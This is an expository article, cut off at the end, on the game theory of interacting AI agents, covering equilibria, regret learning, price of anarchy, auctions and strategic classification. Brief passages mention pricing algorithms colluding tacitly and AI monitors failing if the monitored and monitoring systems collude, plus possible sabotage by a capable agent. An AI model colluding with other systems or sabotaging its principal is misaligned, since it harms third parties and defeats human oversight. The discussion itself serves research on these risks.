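# Strategic behaviour among interacting AI agents and the game-theoretic design of their environments

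## What makes the behaviour of an AI agent strategic?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have long applied it to auctions, price wars and negotiations between firms. It now also applies to AI systems, because people and firms use them to bargain, set prices, bid and share out resources, often against other AI systems. Here, an *agent* is any person, firm or AI system that chooses actions in a shared environment. A *principal* is the person or firm for whom an AI agent acts. An agent is in a strategic situation when its best action depends on what the others do, and it behaves strategically when it takes this into account in choosing how to act.

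Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give a small example in which two principals each send an AI agent to negotiate with the other's. Each principal must first choose whether its agent will communicate in free-form language or a rigid structured protocol. The first has a powerful proprietary model and prefers free-form language. The second runs a more limited open-source model, pays more to process language, and prefers the protocol. If both choose free-form language, the first earns 5 and the second earns 3. If both choose the protocol, the first earns 3 and the second earns 5. If they choose differently, the agents misunderstand each other and each side loses 2. Each principal's best choice therefore depends on what the other chooses, which it has to guess.

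These numbers are only illustrative, but real trades show the same dependence. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' belongings in an office marketplace. Sellers represented by the stronger of two models got an average of $24.18 when the buyer had the weaker model and $18.63 when the buyer had the stronger one.

### One game, played once

A *game* consists of a set of agents, the actions available to each, and a *payoff* for each agent under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent, by whatever standard it or its principal cares about.

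The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI agents, A and B, use the same data service. Each can keep to a fair share (cooperate) or take as much as it can get (defect), which slows the service for the other. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

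An agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the best outcome, given what the others do. If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is A's best response in both cases, so it is a *dominant strategy*, an action that is best whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both defect and each earns 1.

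Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Yet both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. *Welfare*, the sum of all payoffs, is 2 at the equilibrium and 6 under mutual cooperation, so the equilibrium has an efficiency of one third.

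An agent in this game does not need to guess the other's move, since defection is best either way. The choice of format is harder to predict. It has two equilibria in which the formats match, and a third in which each principal picks at random, choosing its own preferred format with probability 7/12. In the third, the formats clash slightly more than half the time, and expected welfare is about 1.8, compared with 8 in the other two. So even if we know that agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, we may not know which one or how good it will be.

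The prisoner's dilemma goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row to see whether people would learn to play the equilibrium. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, and Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solution of a game. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

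### The same game, played again and again

John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that a hundred rounds against the same partner are one long game, so the result is weak evidence of how people would play a single round. He also described a strategy now called *grim trigger*, in which an agent cooperates until the other agent defects once, then defects forever.

Whether this threat works depends on how much the future counts. Let the *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can equally stand for the probability that there will be a next round. If B plays grim trigger, A can cooperate forever and earn 3 in every round, or defect now, earn 5 once, and then earn 1 in every later round:

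Cooperating yields a discounted payoff of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), while defecting yields 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or **δ ≥ 1/2**.

An agent that defects gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later round. At a discount factor of δ = 1/2, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as the current one, so the gain and the loss cancel. The threat of defection is also credible, because once both agents have switched to defection, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

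Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, however patient they are. And if both know which round is the last, the argument for cooperation fails. Nothing can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. That removes the threat of punishment from the round before, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

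Language models cooperate more when they play repeatedly, broadly as the theory predicts. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a set of 2026 experiments in which six models played one another in social dilemmas (games like the one above, where self-interest works against the common good). On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.072 in single rounds and 0.587 when they met repeatedly. Recent models almost always defected in single rounds. Repetition therefore increased cooperation considerably, but the existence of a cooperative equilibrium did not guarantee that the models would find it.

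### Outside advice and learning from experience

Nash equilibrium assumes that agents choose independently. A *mediator*, a party that improves a game's outcome without playing in it, can sometimes do better by coordinating their choices. In the format example, suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends free-form language to both principals on heads and the protocol to both on tails. Each principal knows that the other has heard the same recommendation, and departing from it alone would reduce that principal's payoff from 5 or 3 to −2. The formats always match, welfare stays at 8, and each principal earns 4 on average. No Nash equilibrium of this game gives both a welfare of 8 and equal expected payoffs.

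Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 as *correlated equilibrium*. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having seen its recommendation, can gain by doing something else while the others follow theirs. *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2017) gives the everyday example of a traffic light, where a driver who sees green can infer that drivers on the cross street see red.

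A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a weaker condition. Each agent decides before seeing any recommendation whether to follow them all, and its only alternative is to play one fixed action every time. Roth illustrates the difference with a game in which two agents each pick A, B or C. Both earn 1 if they match on A or on B, and both lose 1.1 if they match on C. If one picks A and the other B, each loses 1. If only one picks C, both get 0. A mediator recommends a match on A, on B or on C, each a third of the time. Following the recommendations earns 0.3 on average, while always playing A or always playing B earns 0, and always playing C earns less than that. An agent that has to commit in advance will therefore follow the recommendations, even though in the third of cases where it is told to play C, it would do better to play A or B.

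This notion is weak, but it matters because it describes where many learning algorithms end up. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the one action that was best in hindsight, if everyone else's actions had stayed the same. A low-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

To see where such algorithms lead, take the full record of a long game and imagine a mediator that picks one past round at random and recommends to each agent the action it took in that round. An agent's average regret is exactly what it would gain by ignoring this mediator and always playing its best fixed action. If every agent's average regret is near zero, no agent can gain much that way, and the record of play is, up to a small error, a coarse correlated equilibrium. Barakat (2025), in *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in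 General-Sum Games*, traces the result to James Hannan in 1957. (Algorithms with low *swap regret*, a stricter measure, lead to correlated equilibrium proper.)

The agents need not know each other's payoffs for this. For one standard algorithm, Roth bounds the number of rounds needed at 4 log(k)/ε², where k is the number of actions and ε is the tolerated error. With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 920 rounds, however many agents take part. No such general guarantee exists for Nash equilibria, which, as Barakat notes, are hard to compute even in games with two agents.

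The guarantee concerns the record as a whole, though, and low regret does not always mean that an agent has played well. Two agents that sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma each earn 3 a round. In hindsight, with the other's moves held fixed, each would have earned 5 by defecting, so each has a regret of 2 per round. The measure leaves out the threat of retaliation that made cooperation worthwhile. An algorithm that drives its regret per round to zero in this game must end up defecting in nearly every round.

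### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of interacting AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives agree.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that want the same thing. In an experiment for the report, the researchers trained one model on American driving conventions, where drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how much damage a clash does, but because the researchers chose conventions that clash, it does not show how often one will occur. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to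 become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating.

They are less hopeful about *conflict*, their term for any case in which agents with different but overlapping objectives reach a Pareto-inefficient outcome. Mutual defection is the simplest example. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, groups of language models had to share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution, and even the best models of the time kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs. Those models are now old, but greater ability has not obviously helped. Tewolde cites a 2025 finding that models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less in social dilemmas. Conflict can also arise when every AI agent serves its own principal faithfully, because the principals' interests may diverge.

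*Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, typically because it harms a third party. The same grim trigger calculation applies when the two agents are sellers and "cooperate" means "keep the price high". A price above the one-shot Nash equilibrium price is *supracompetitive*, and sellers who sustain such prices without any agreement or communication engage in *tacit collusion*. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues summarise, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% across all markets with more than one. Collusion is inferred from those margins, though Hammond and colleagues consider the inference strong.

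### What a designer can change

Someone who runs a marketplace or regulates one can try to prevent such failures in two ways. One is to change the rules of the interaction: which actions it permits, who pays whom, what each agent knows, how often the same agents meet. The other is to change which agents enter it, for example by limiting the models that principals may use. (Principals' choice of which AI agents to deploy is a game in its own right, the *agent design game*.)

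Changing the rules of a game can substantially affect how current models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of two-agent games in which each agent has two actions, added classic remedies such as binding contracts to the description of each game. The share of play that maximised welfare rose for every model, by between 0.04 and 0.31. The descriptions stipulate that the contracts are binding, so the benchmark does not test whether they could be enforced.

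The best rules for a market of AI agents can depend on which models are available. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used data on 13 language models that bargained, negotiated and persuaded under many different rules to compute which rules a regulator would pick before and after a new model became available. After 43% to 53% of releases, the old rules were no longer the best. In some of these cases, no agent used the new model in the end, but the regulator still changed the rules because agents would have used it under the old ones.

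A designer must also ask how robust a scheme is, in two senses. *Robustness to uncertainty* is the ability to work even when some of the designer's assumptions are wrong. Suppose a designer relies on grim trigger to keep two agents cooperating, believing that δ is 0.6 when it is really 0.4. Cooperation is then not an equilibrium, and the scheme fails. *Robustness to misbehaviour* is the ability to withstand participants who fail, attack or collude. The scheme lacks this too, because even if δ really is 0.6, a single defection by a malfunctioning agent makes both agents defect forever, and each then earns 1 a round instead of 3.

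Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, study strategic behaviour because some of their safeguards are games in which one AI system monitors another or argues against it. Such a safeguard can fail if the two systems collude. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a problem about contracts that are robust to an agent's unknown actions. Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a principal who does not know every action open to an agent gets the best worst-case outcome from a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the result. The proof assumes that none of the unknown actions, such as sabotage, could do the principal severe harm. UK AISI does not want to make that assumption when the agent is a capable AI system.

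## How much is lost when every agent pursues its own goal?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two self-interested agents lose two thirds of the welfare they could have had. Computer scientists measure such losses across whole classes of games with the *price of anarchy*, a ratio that Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1999. It compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead. For both ratios, a value of 1 means no loss.

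The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. In the game where two principals choose a communication format, the price of stability is 1 because the formats match in the best equilibria. The price of anarchy is about 4.4 because welfare falls from 8 to about 1.8 when both principals pick at random.

The price of anarchy does not measure how likely the worst equilibrium is, and the price of stability leaves out how agents would find the best one. The price of stability is therefore most informative when a mediator can recommend the best equilibrium to the agents. Neither ratio shows who bears the loss. Both also depend on which outcome is given a payoff of zero. Adding 100 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's behaviour, but it reduces the price of anarchy from 3 to 1.02. Hartline (2026) responds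 in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* that in auctions and trade, zero naturally means that no sale takes place.

### Two servers and a toll

Suppose that many AI agents send requests, each agent accounting for a negligible share of the total. A request can go to a server with a fixed delay of 1, or to a shared server whose delay equals its load, the fraction of all requests it receives. The economist Arthur Pigou described the same situation with two roads.

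The shared server is never slower than the fixed one, so every agent uses it. Its load is then 1, and so is everyone's delay. If only a fraction x of the requests went there, the average delay would be

x · x + (1 − x) · 1,

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. Half of the agents could move to the fixed server at no cost to themselves, and the other half would then wait half as long. But no agent has a reason to be among those that move.

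A toll on the shared server can bring the load to its best level. If the toll is 1/2, measured in units of delay, an agent there bears a total of x + 1/2. This equals the fixed server's delay of 1 when x = 1/2, so the load settles there. The agents are no better off, since those on the shared server bear a delay of 1/2 plus a toll of 1/2, and the others still wait 1. The whole gain of 1/4 is toll revenue, and the agents benefit only if the designer returns it to them.

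To set this toll, the designer must know the delays of both servers and how much money a unit of delay is worth to the agents. Suppose the fixed server's delay is really 0.6. The best load on the shared server is then 0.3, but a toll of 1/2 reduces it to 0.1. A toll that always equals the current load avoids this mistake. An agent on the shared server then bears a delay of x plus a toll of x. The total is 0.6 at x = 0.3 and 1 at x = 1/2, so the load is right whether the fixed server's delay is 0.6 or 1. This is a *marginal-cost toll*, which charges each agent for the delay it adds for others. It is also *local*, a term used in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019), because it depends only on the server it applies to, and the designer need not know what alternatives the agents have.

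### A free link that slows everyone down

Adding capacity can make delays longer. Suppose each request needs two steps and can take either of two routes. One route goes through shared server A and then a server with a fixed delay of 1. The other goes through a server with a fixed delay of 1 and then shared server B. The delay at each shared server equals the fraction of requests it handles. The agents split evenly between the routes, and everyone's delay is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5.

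An engineer now adds an instant link from A to B, so a request can use both shared servers and skip both fixed ones. The delay at A or B never exceeds 1, so the new route is never slower than an old one. Every agent takes it, both shared servers carry the full load, and everyone's delay rises to 2. An agent that switches back alone gains nothing, because the old routes now take 2 as well. This is Braess's paradox, with the numbers used in UT Arlington's *CSE 6319 Notes 2* (2024). The best possible delay is still 1.5, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3.

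Sakos (2025) explains in *Lecture 15* that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio when delays are linear in load and each agent is negligible, however large the network. The ratio can be larger when delays rise more steeply. If the shared server's delay in Pigou's example were the tenth power of its load, the ratio would be about 3.5.

### One bound for many games

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives a condition that bounds the ratio for a whole class of games at once. Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost in outcome s, and C(s) the total cost. Take any two outcomes, s and s\*. Starting from s, let each agent in turn switch alone to its action in s\*, and add up the costs that these agents would bear. The game is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for every such pair,

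Σ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s),

where s₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i. When λ and μ are small, agents cannot do one another much harm.

Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and s\* the best outcome. No agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the sum on the left. It follows that C(s) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s), and if μ is below 1, rearranging gives

**C(s) / C(s\*) ≤ λ / (1 − μ).**

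Consider servers whose delay equals the number of agents using them, so that each agent now makes a noticeable difference. Suppose z agents use a server in s, and y agents use it in s\*. An agent that switches to it finds at most z + 1 agents there, including itself, so the y agents together bear at most y(z + 1). For all whole numbers y and z,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Here y² and z² are the total delays at that server in s\* and s. Summing over all servers shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the bound is (5/3) ÷ (2/3) = 5/2. The same holds for any delay linear in load.

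A game with three agents and six servers reaches this bound. Each agent chooses between a short plan and a long one, trying to minimise the total delay at the servers it uses.

| | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | G1, H1 | G2, H2, H3 |
| **Agent 2** | G2, H2 | G3, H3, H1 |
| **Agent 3** | G3, H3 | G1, H1, H2 |

If all three agents use their short plans, each has a delay of 2. If all three use their long plans, each is alone on its G server and shares both of its H servers, so its delay is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If one agent then switched to its short plan, its delay would be 2 + 3 = 5. No agent gains by switching alone, so the long plans are an equilibrium, with a total delay of 15 instead of the 6 under the short plans.

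Roughgarden's proof uses the equilibrium assumption only once, to compare each agent's cost with what it would be if the agent switched to one fixed action, the one it takes in the best outcome. Low regret guarantees the same comparison on average over many rounds, so the bound also covers agents that learn with low regret, even if they never settle on an equilibrium. If each agent in the three-agent game has a regret of 0.1 per round, the average total delay is at most 15 + 0.3/(1 − 1/3) = 15.45. The bound also weakens only gradually when agents optimise imperfectly. If no agent's cost is more than 10% above what it could achieve by switching, the bound for linear delays rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

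Some price-of-anarchy bounds do not extend to agents that randomise or learn. When every agent picks one of several parallel servers with linear delays, the price of anarchy is 4/3 for equilibria in which no agent randomises. Roughgarden points out that it is higher when agents randomise, and learning agents can do at least as badly.

### Better worst cases, worse best cases

Marginal-cost tolls are ideal when each agent has a negligible effect on delay, but they can do harm when each agent's effect is significant. In the three-agent game, the marginal-cost toll at a server with x users is x − 1, the delay that each user adds for the others. If all agents use their long plans, each agent's delay plus tolls is 7, and would be 8 if it switched alone. Each agent was indifferent between the two plans without tolls, but now strictly prefers the long one, which is worse for everyone when all agents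 use it.

Paccagnan and colleagues found that, across all games with linear delays, marginal-cost tolls raise the price of anarchy from 2.5 to 3. They also computed the optimal local tolls, which reduce it to 2.012. Earlier tolls that use information about the whole network achieve 2, so tolls based on local information can do almost as well.

*The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) then shows how this improvement affects the best equilibrium.

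| Tolls | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| Marginal-cost | 3 | 1 |
| Local tolls that minimise the price of anarchy | 2.012 | 2.012 |

Under the tolls that are best for the worst case, even the best equilibrium in some games has twice the minimum cost. This is because marginal-cost tolls are the only local tolls that always make the best outcome an equilibrium. In some games a higher toll makes an agent avoid a server it should use, and in others a lower toll makes an agent use a server it should avoid. A designer who departs from marginal-cost tolls to remove bad equilibria therefore also removes some good ones.

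Compared with having no tolls, some local tolls reduce the price of anarchy to 2.381 while keeping the price of stability at 1.577 or less. Beyond that, the choice of tolls depends on how much the designer can influence which equilibrium the agents reach. Marginal-cost tolls can work well with a mediator whose recommendations agents follow, but a designer who leaves agents to learn by themselves has more reason to protect against the worst case.

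### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. An agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so agents bid less than that. If the agent with the highest value lowers its bid by more than a rival does, the item goes to the wrong agent. (Other payment rules, covered later, make truthful bidding optimal.)

An argument similar to smoothness bounds the loss. Let v be the highest value. If the agent with that value bid v/2, it would either win and gain v/2, or lose because a rival had already bid at least v/2. Either way, its payoff from this bid plus the current price is at least v/2. In equilibrium, no agent expects to do better by switching to such a bid. Since all payoffs plus the price add up to welfare, expected welfare is at least half of the maximum.

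Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos raised this share to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, in 2013 by considering a random alternative bid instead of v/2. Their result applies to Bayes–Nash equilibria, in which each agent knows its own value and the distribution of the others' values. In *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022), Jin and Lu proved that if the values are independent, the share is at least 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

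Hartline separates two sources of loss in auctions where winners pay their bids. One is *aggregate uncertainty*, meaning that agents do not know which bid will win. If they did, the agent with the highest value would bid just enough to beat its rivals, and a first-price auction of one item would be fully efficient. Uncertainty alone reduces welfare by at most 1/e of the optimum, about 37%. The other is *unpriced externalities*, losses a winner imposes on other bidders that the price does not reflect.

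To see the effect of unpriced externalities, suppose an auctioneer sells 100 items and accepts the compatible set of bids with the highest total. Two agents each want all 100 items or nothing, and value the full set at 1. A hundred other agents each want a different single item, and value it at 1. If both large bidders bid 1 and everyone else bids 0, one large bidder wins. A small bidder acting alone would have to bid its full value to displace the winner, so no agent gains by changing its bid. Welfare is 1, but it would be 100 if the small bidders won all the items.

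The auctioneer can do better by ranking bids by their size divided by the square root of the number of items they cover, then accepting them in that order and skipping any that conflict with bids already accepted. The large bids now have a score of 1/10, so a small bidder can win its item with a bid just above 0.1, and the bad equilibrium disappears. Without uncertainty, this raises the guaranteed share of welfare for 100 items from 1% to 10%. To cover uncertainty, Hartline multiplies this share by 1 − 1/e, which gives about 6%.

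### Automated bidders in advertising

Many advertisers give bidding software a budget or a target. A common instruction is to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the total value won. Such a bidder may pay more than an item is worth if it has won others cheaply, so the argument from profits no longer applies. Welfare is still at least half of the maximum. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) gives a short proof of this 2019 result. In equilibrium, every bidder bids at least its value for each item. If an item goes to the wrong bidder, its price is at least its value to the right one. So the value lost on misallocated items is at most total payments, which are at most the total value won.

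*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) proves the same bound for two auctions that sell ranked advertising positions, and shows that no better bound is possible for either. One is the generalised second-price auction, in which each winner pays according to the next bid below its own. The other is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which is fully efficient when bidders maximise profit and bid truthfully, so the loss there comes from the instructions that advertisers give their software.

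Budgets add a further loss. In *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) studied bidders that maximise profit within a budget and learn with low regret. They measured *liquid welfare*, which counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. The price of anarchy is 2.188 when several items are sold in separate first-price auctions, so up to 54% of the best possible liquid welfare can be lost. In the generalised second-price auction it is 2.582, and up to 61% can be lost. If each bidder must set all its first-price bids by multiplying its values by a single factor, the bound of 2.188 still holds when bidders maximise profit within their budgets, but the loss has no limit when they maximise value instead.

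### How typical are the worst cases?

A common objection is that such ratios are a poor guide to what usually happens. Chandan and colleagues generated 100,000 random games with four agents, ten servers and linear delays, and the ratio in every game was well below the theoretical worst case. The worst equilibria may also be easy to disrupt. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any congestion game that reaches the worst-case ratio, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best outcome. This is true of the three-agent game, where a tiny flat toll on every server would make the short plan a dominant strategy, because it uses two servers and the long plan uses three.

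Auctions among AI agents may also be more efficient than the general bounds suggest. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, simulated a market in which 110 language models bid for the right to answer users' prompts. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of a correct answer minus its running cost. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare in a typical equilibrium, and still achieved 98.8% when the researchers made each bidder choose the nearly optimal bids that were worst for welfare. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average performance on that type achieved only 89.4%.

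This is good evidence that 63% is too pessimistic for a crowded market, but weaker evidence about markets in general. The models were older open ones, and an algorithm computed their bids using the true distribution of their rivals' values. The loss also depended on the mix of models. It was 5.1% in a group with one strong model and three weak ones, and 0.8% in a group with two of each.

The main reply to the objection is that designers often do not know which case is typical, and a worst-case guarantee holds regardless. They can also tighten the guarantee with a few facts about their own market. Trivedi and colleagues show that if at least two bidders always have values of at least a fraction α of the expected highest value, a first-price auction achieves at least (1 − 1/e) + α/e of the best welfare. With α = 1/2, that is 82%. A more general version of this bound, which allows close rivals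 to be absent for some prompts, guarantees 79.9% in the simulated market. A platform without close rivals among its bidders can enter its own model, announce that model's value for each prompt and bid exactly that value. If this model is worth half as much as the best one on average, the guarantee is again 82%.

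## How do people and firms adapt to AI systems that judge them?

Many AI systems judge people and firms by information they can alter, such as an application, a product listing or a web page. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts to admit pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

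Hardt and colleagues model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a move before the other responds. The designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants and commits to it. Each applicant then sees the rule and alters their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The designer wants to sort applicants by their original features, so it needs the rule that works best after everyone has responded, which is often not the rule that best fits past data.

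### Raising the bar

Suppose applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and anyone with at least 5 is qualified. Each applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 for each point of score they fake. Applicants who would break even by faking choose to fake.

If the designer sets the bar at 5, applicants with true scores between 4 and 5 fake the missing part of a point. The designer wrongly accepts these applicants, who make up 10% of the total. Applicants below 4 do nothing, because acceptance isn't worth faking more than one point. If the designer raises the bar to 6, only applicants with true scores of at least 5 will reach it, so the designer makes no mistakes.

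However, qualified applicants with true scores between 5 and 6 now have to fake as well. An applicant with a score of 5.2, who would have been accepted without faking under the lower bar, must now fake at a cost of 0.8, and one who is too honest to fake is rejected. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that qualified applicants must bear to be accepted. At a bar of 6, one in five qualified applicants has to fake, at an average cost of 0.5, so the social burden is 0.1.

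| Bar | Mistakes, as a share of all applicants | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% (unqualified, accepted) | 0 |
| 5.5 | 5% (unqualified, accepted) | 0.025 |
| 6 | none | 0.1 |
| 6.5 | 5% (qualified, rejected) | 0.225 |

A bar of 5.5 removes half of the mistakes with a quarter of the burden, so a designer who cares about both may set the bar below 6. A bar above 6 leads to more mistakes and a greater burden than a bar of 6.

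Milli and colleagues proved that the conflict is general. One rule would be the most accurate if nobody gamed it, and any rule that is more accurate than this one under gaming also has a higher social burden. The proof assumes that looking worse takes no effort and that looking better takes more effort the greater the improvement. An applicant looks better by having features associated with a higher chance of being qualified.

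The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose faking costs some applicants 2 per point. For one of them with a true score of 5.2, reaching a bar of 6 would cost 1.6, which is more than acceptance is worth. This applicant doesn't fake and is rejected, while an equally qualified applicant with the usual costs fakes and gets in.

The best rule can be hard to compute when it uses many features instead of one score. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books example, where each state has its own price. They also prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can also be hard to find a rule that only has to beat similar rules.

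### Faking and improving

In this example, applicants raise their scores without becoming more qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes this as the classical assumption of the field. But applicants can also study, which raises their underlying quality as well as the score the designer observes. This is called *improvement*, to distinguish it from *gaming*, which changes only what the designer observes. If an applicant with a true score of 4.3 learns enough to reach 5, the designer is right to accept them and has no reason to raise the threshold to keep them out.

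In a single round, applicants either improve or game the classifier, whichever is easier. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier result that a designer can get them to improve only if some way of improving is easier than every way of gaming.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that repeated assessment relaxes this condition. Suppose that learning a point takes 1.5 units of effort and faking one takes 1. At the next assessment, 90% of a learned point remains, but none of a faked one. If applicants give that assessment 0.8 times the weight of the current one, learning a point now saves them 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.08 units later. The net effort of learning is then only 0.42 units, so a well-chosen rule can make studying worthwhile. No rule could do so if the net effort were above 1 unit.

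### Predictions that change their own data

Applicants who fake their scores also change the data the designer will use to build its next rule. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this feedback in general, with strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the data it is meant to predict. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

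Let L(θ, θ′) be the average error of model θ on the data that arise when model θ′ is in use. Then

- θ is *stable* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, θ) for every other model φ, so that retraining on the new data returns the same model;
- θ is *optimal* if L(θ, θ) ≤ L(φ, φ) for every other model φ, so that no other model would have a lower error on the data that it would itself bring about.

Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, with numbers adapted from an example by Perdomo and colleagues. When the bank predicts a default rate of 50% + θ for the riskier group and 50% − θ for the safer one, the true rates are 70% + 0.2θ and 30% − 0.2θ. If the bank starts by predicting 50% for everyone, 70% of the riskier group default. It retrains and predicts 70% for that group, and 74% default. It then predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. The predictions settle at 75%, where they match the true rate.

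The optimal model predicts an 83.3% chance of default for the riskier group, of whom 76.7% then default. It overstates the risk, but its mean squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because the higher prediction makes the outcome less uncertain. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's error. Compared with the stable model, it leads more of the riskier group to default (76.7% against 75%) and fewer of the safer group (23.3% against 25%).

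In the applicant example, retraining stops at a bar of 5.5, even though a bar of 6 would remove all mistakes. Suppose that after each intake the designer learns who was really qualified and picks the bar that would have made the fewest mistakes on the scores just submitted. At a bar slightly above 5, most applicants who land exactly on the bar are unqualified, so the designer raises it a little. The bar keeps rising until it reaches 5.5, where half of those on the bar are qualified and a further rise no longer looks useful.

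Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

**ε < γ/β.**

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, or how far they shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function, which measures the model's error, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. All stable and optimal models are then also close together, as long as the loss does not change too sharply when the data change.

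If the condition fails, there may be no stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. Every confident forecast is then wrong, and an app that learns only from the previous day's traffic will alternate forever between predicting a jam and predicting none.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that randomisation solves this problem. If the designer picks at random among all the models that a low-regret algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable up to the algorithm's average regret, however strongly people react. In the traffic example, the app only needs to learn from the whole record instead of the last day. Its forecast then approaches 50% and a jam occurs on about half of all days, so the forecast is stable but doesn't help drivers.

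### Cover letters after AI

Raising the bar works only while the cost of faking is high. If each faked point cost 0.2 instead of 1, the designer would have to raise the bar to 10 to keep out the unqualified, and qualified applicants would lose, on average, half the value of acceptance in reaching it. At 0.1 or less, no one would lose by faking a perfect score, so the designer could learn nothing from scores.

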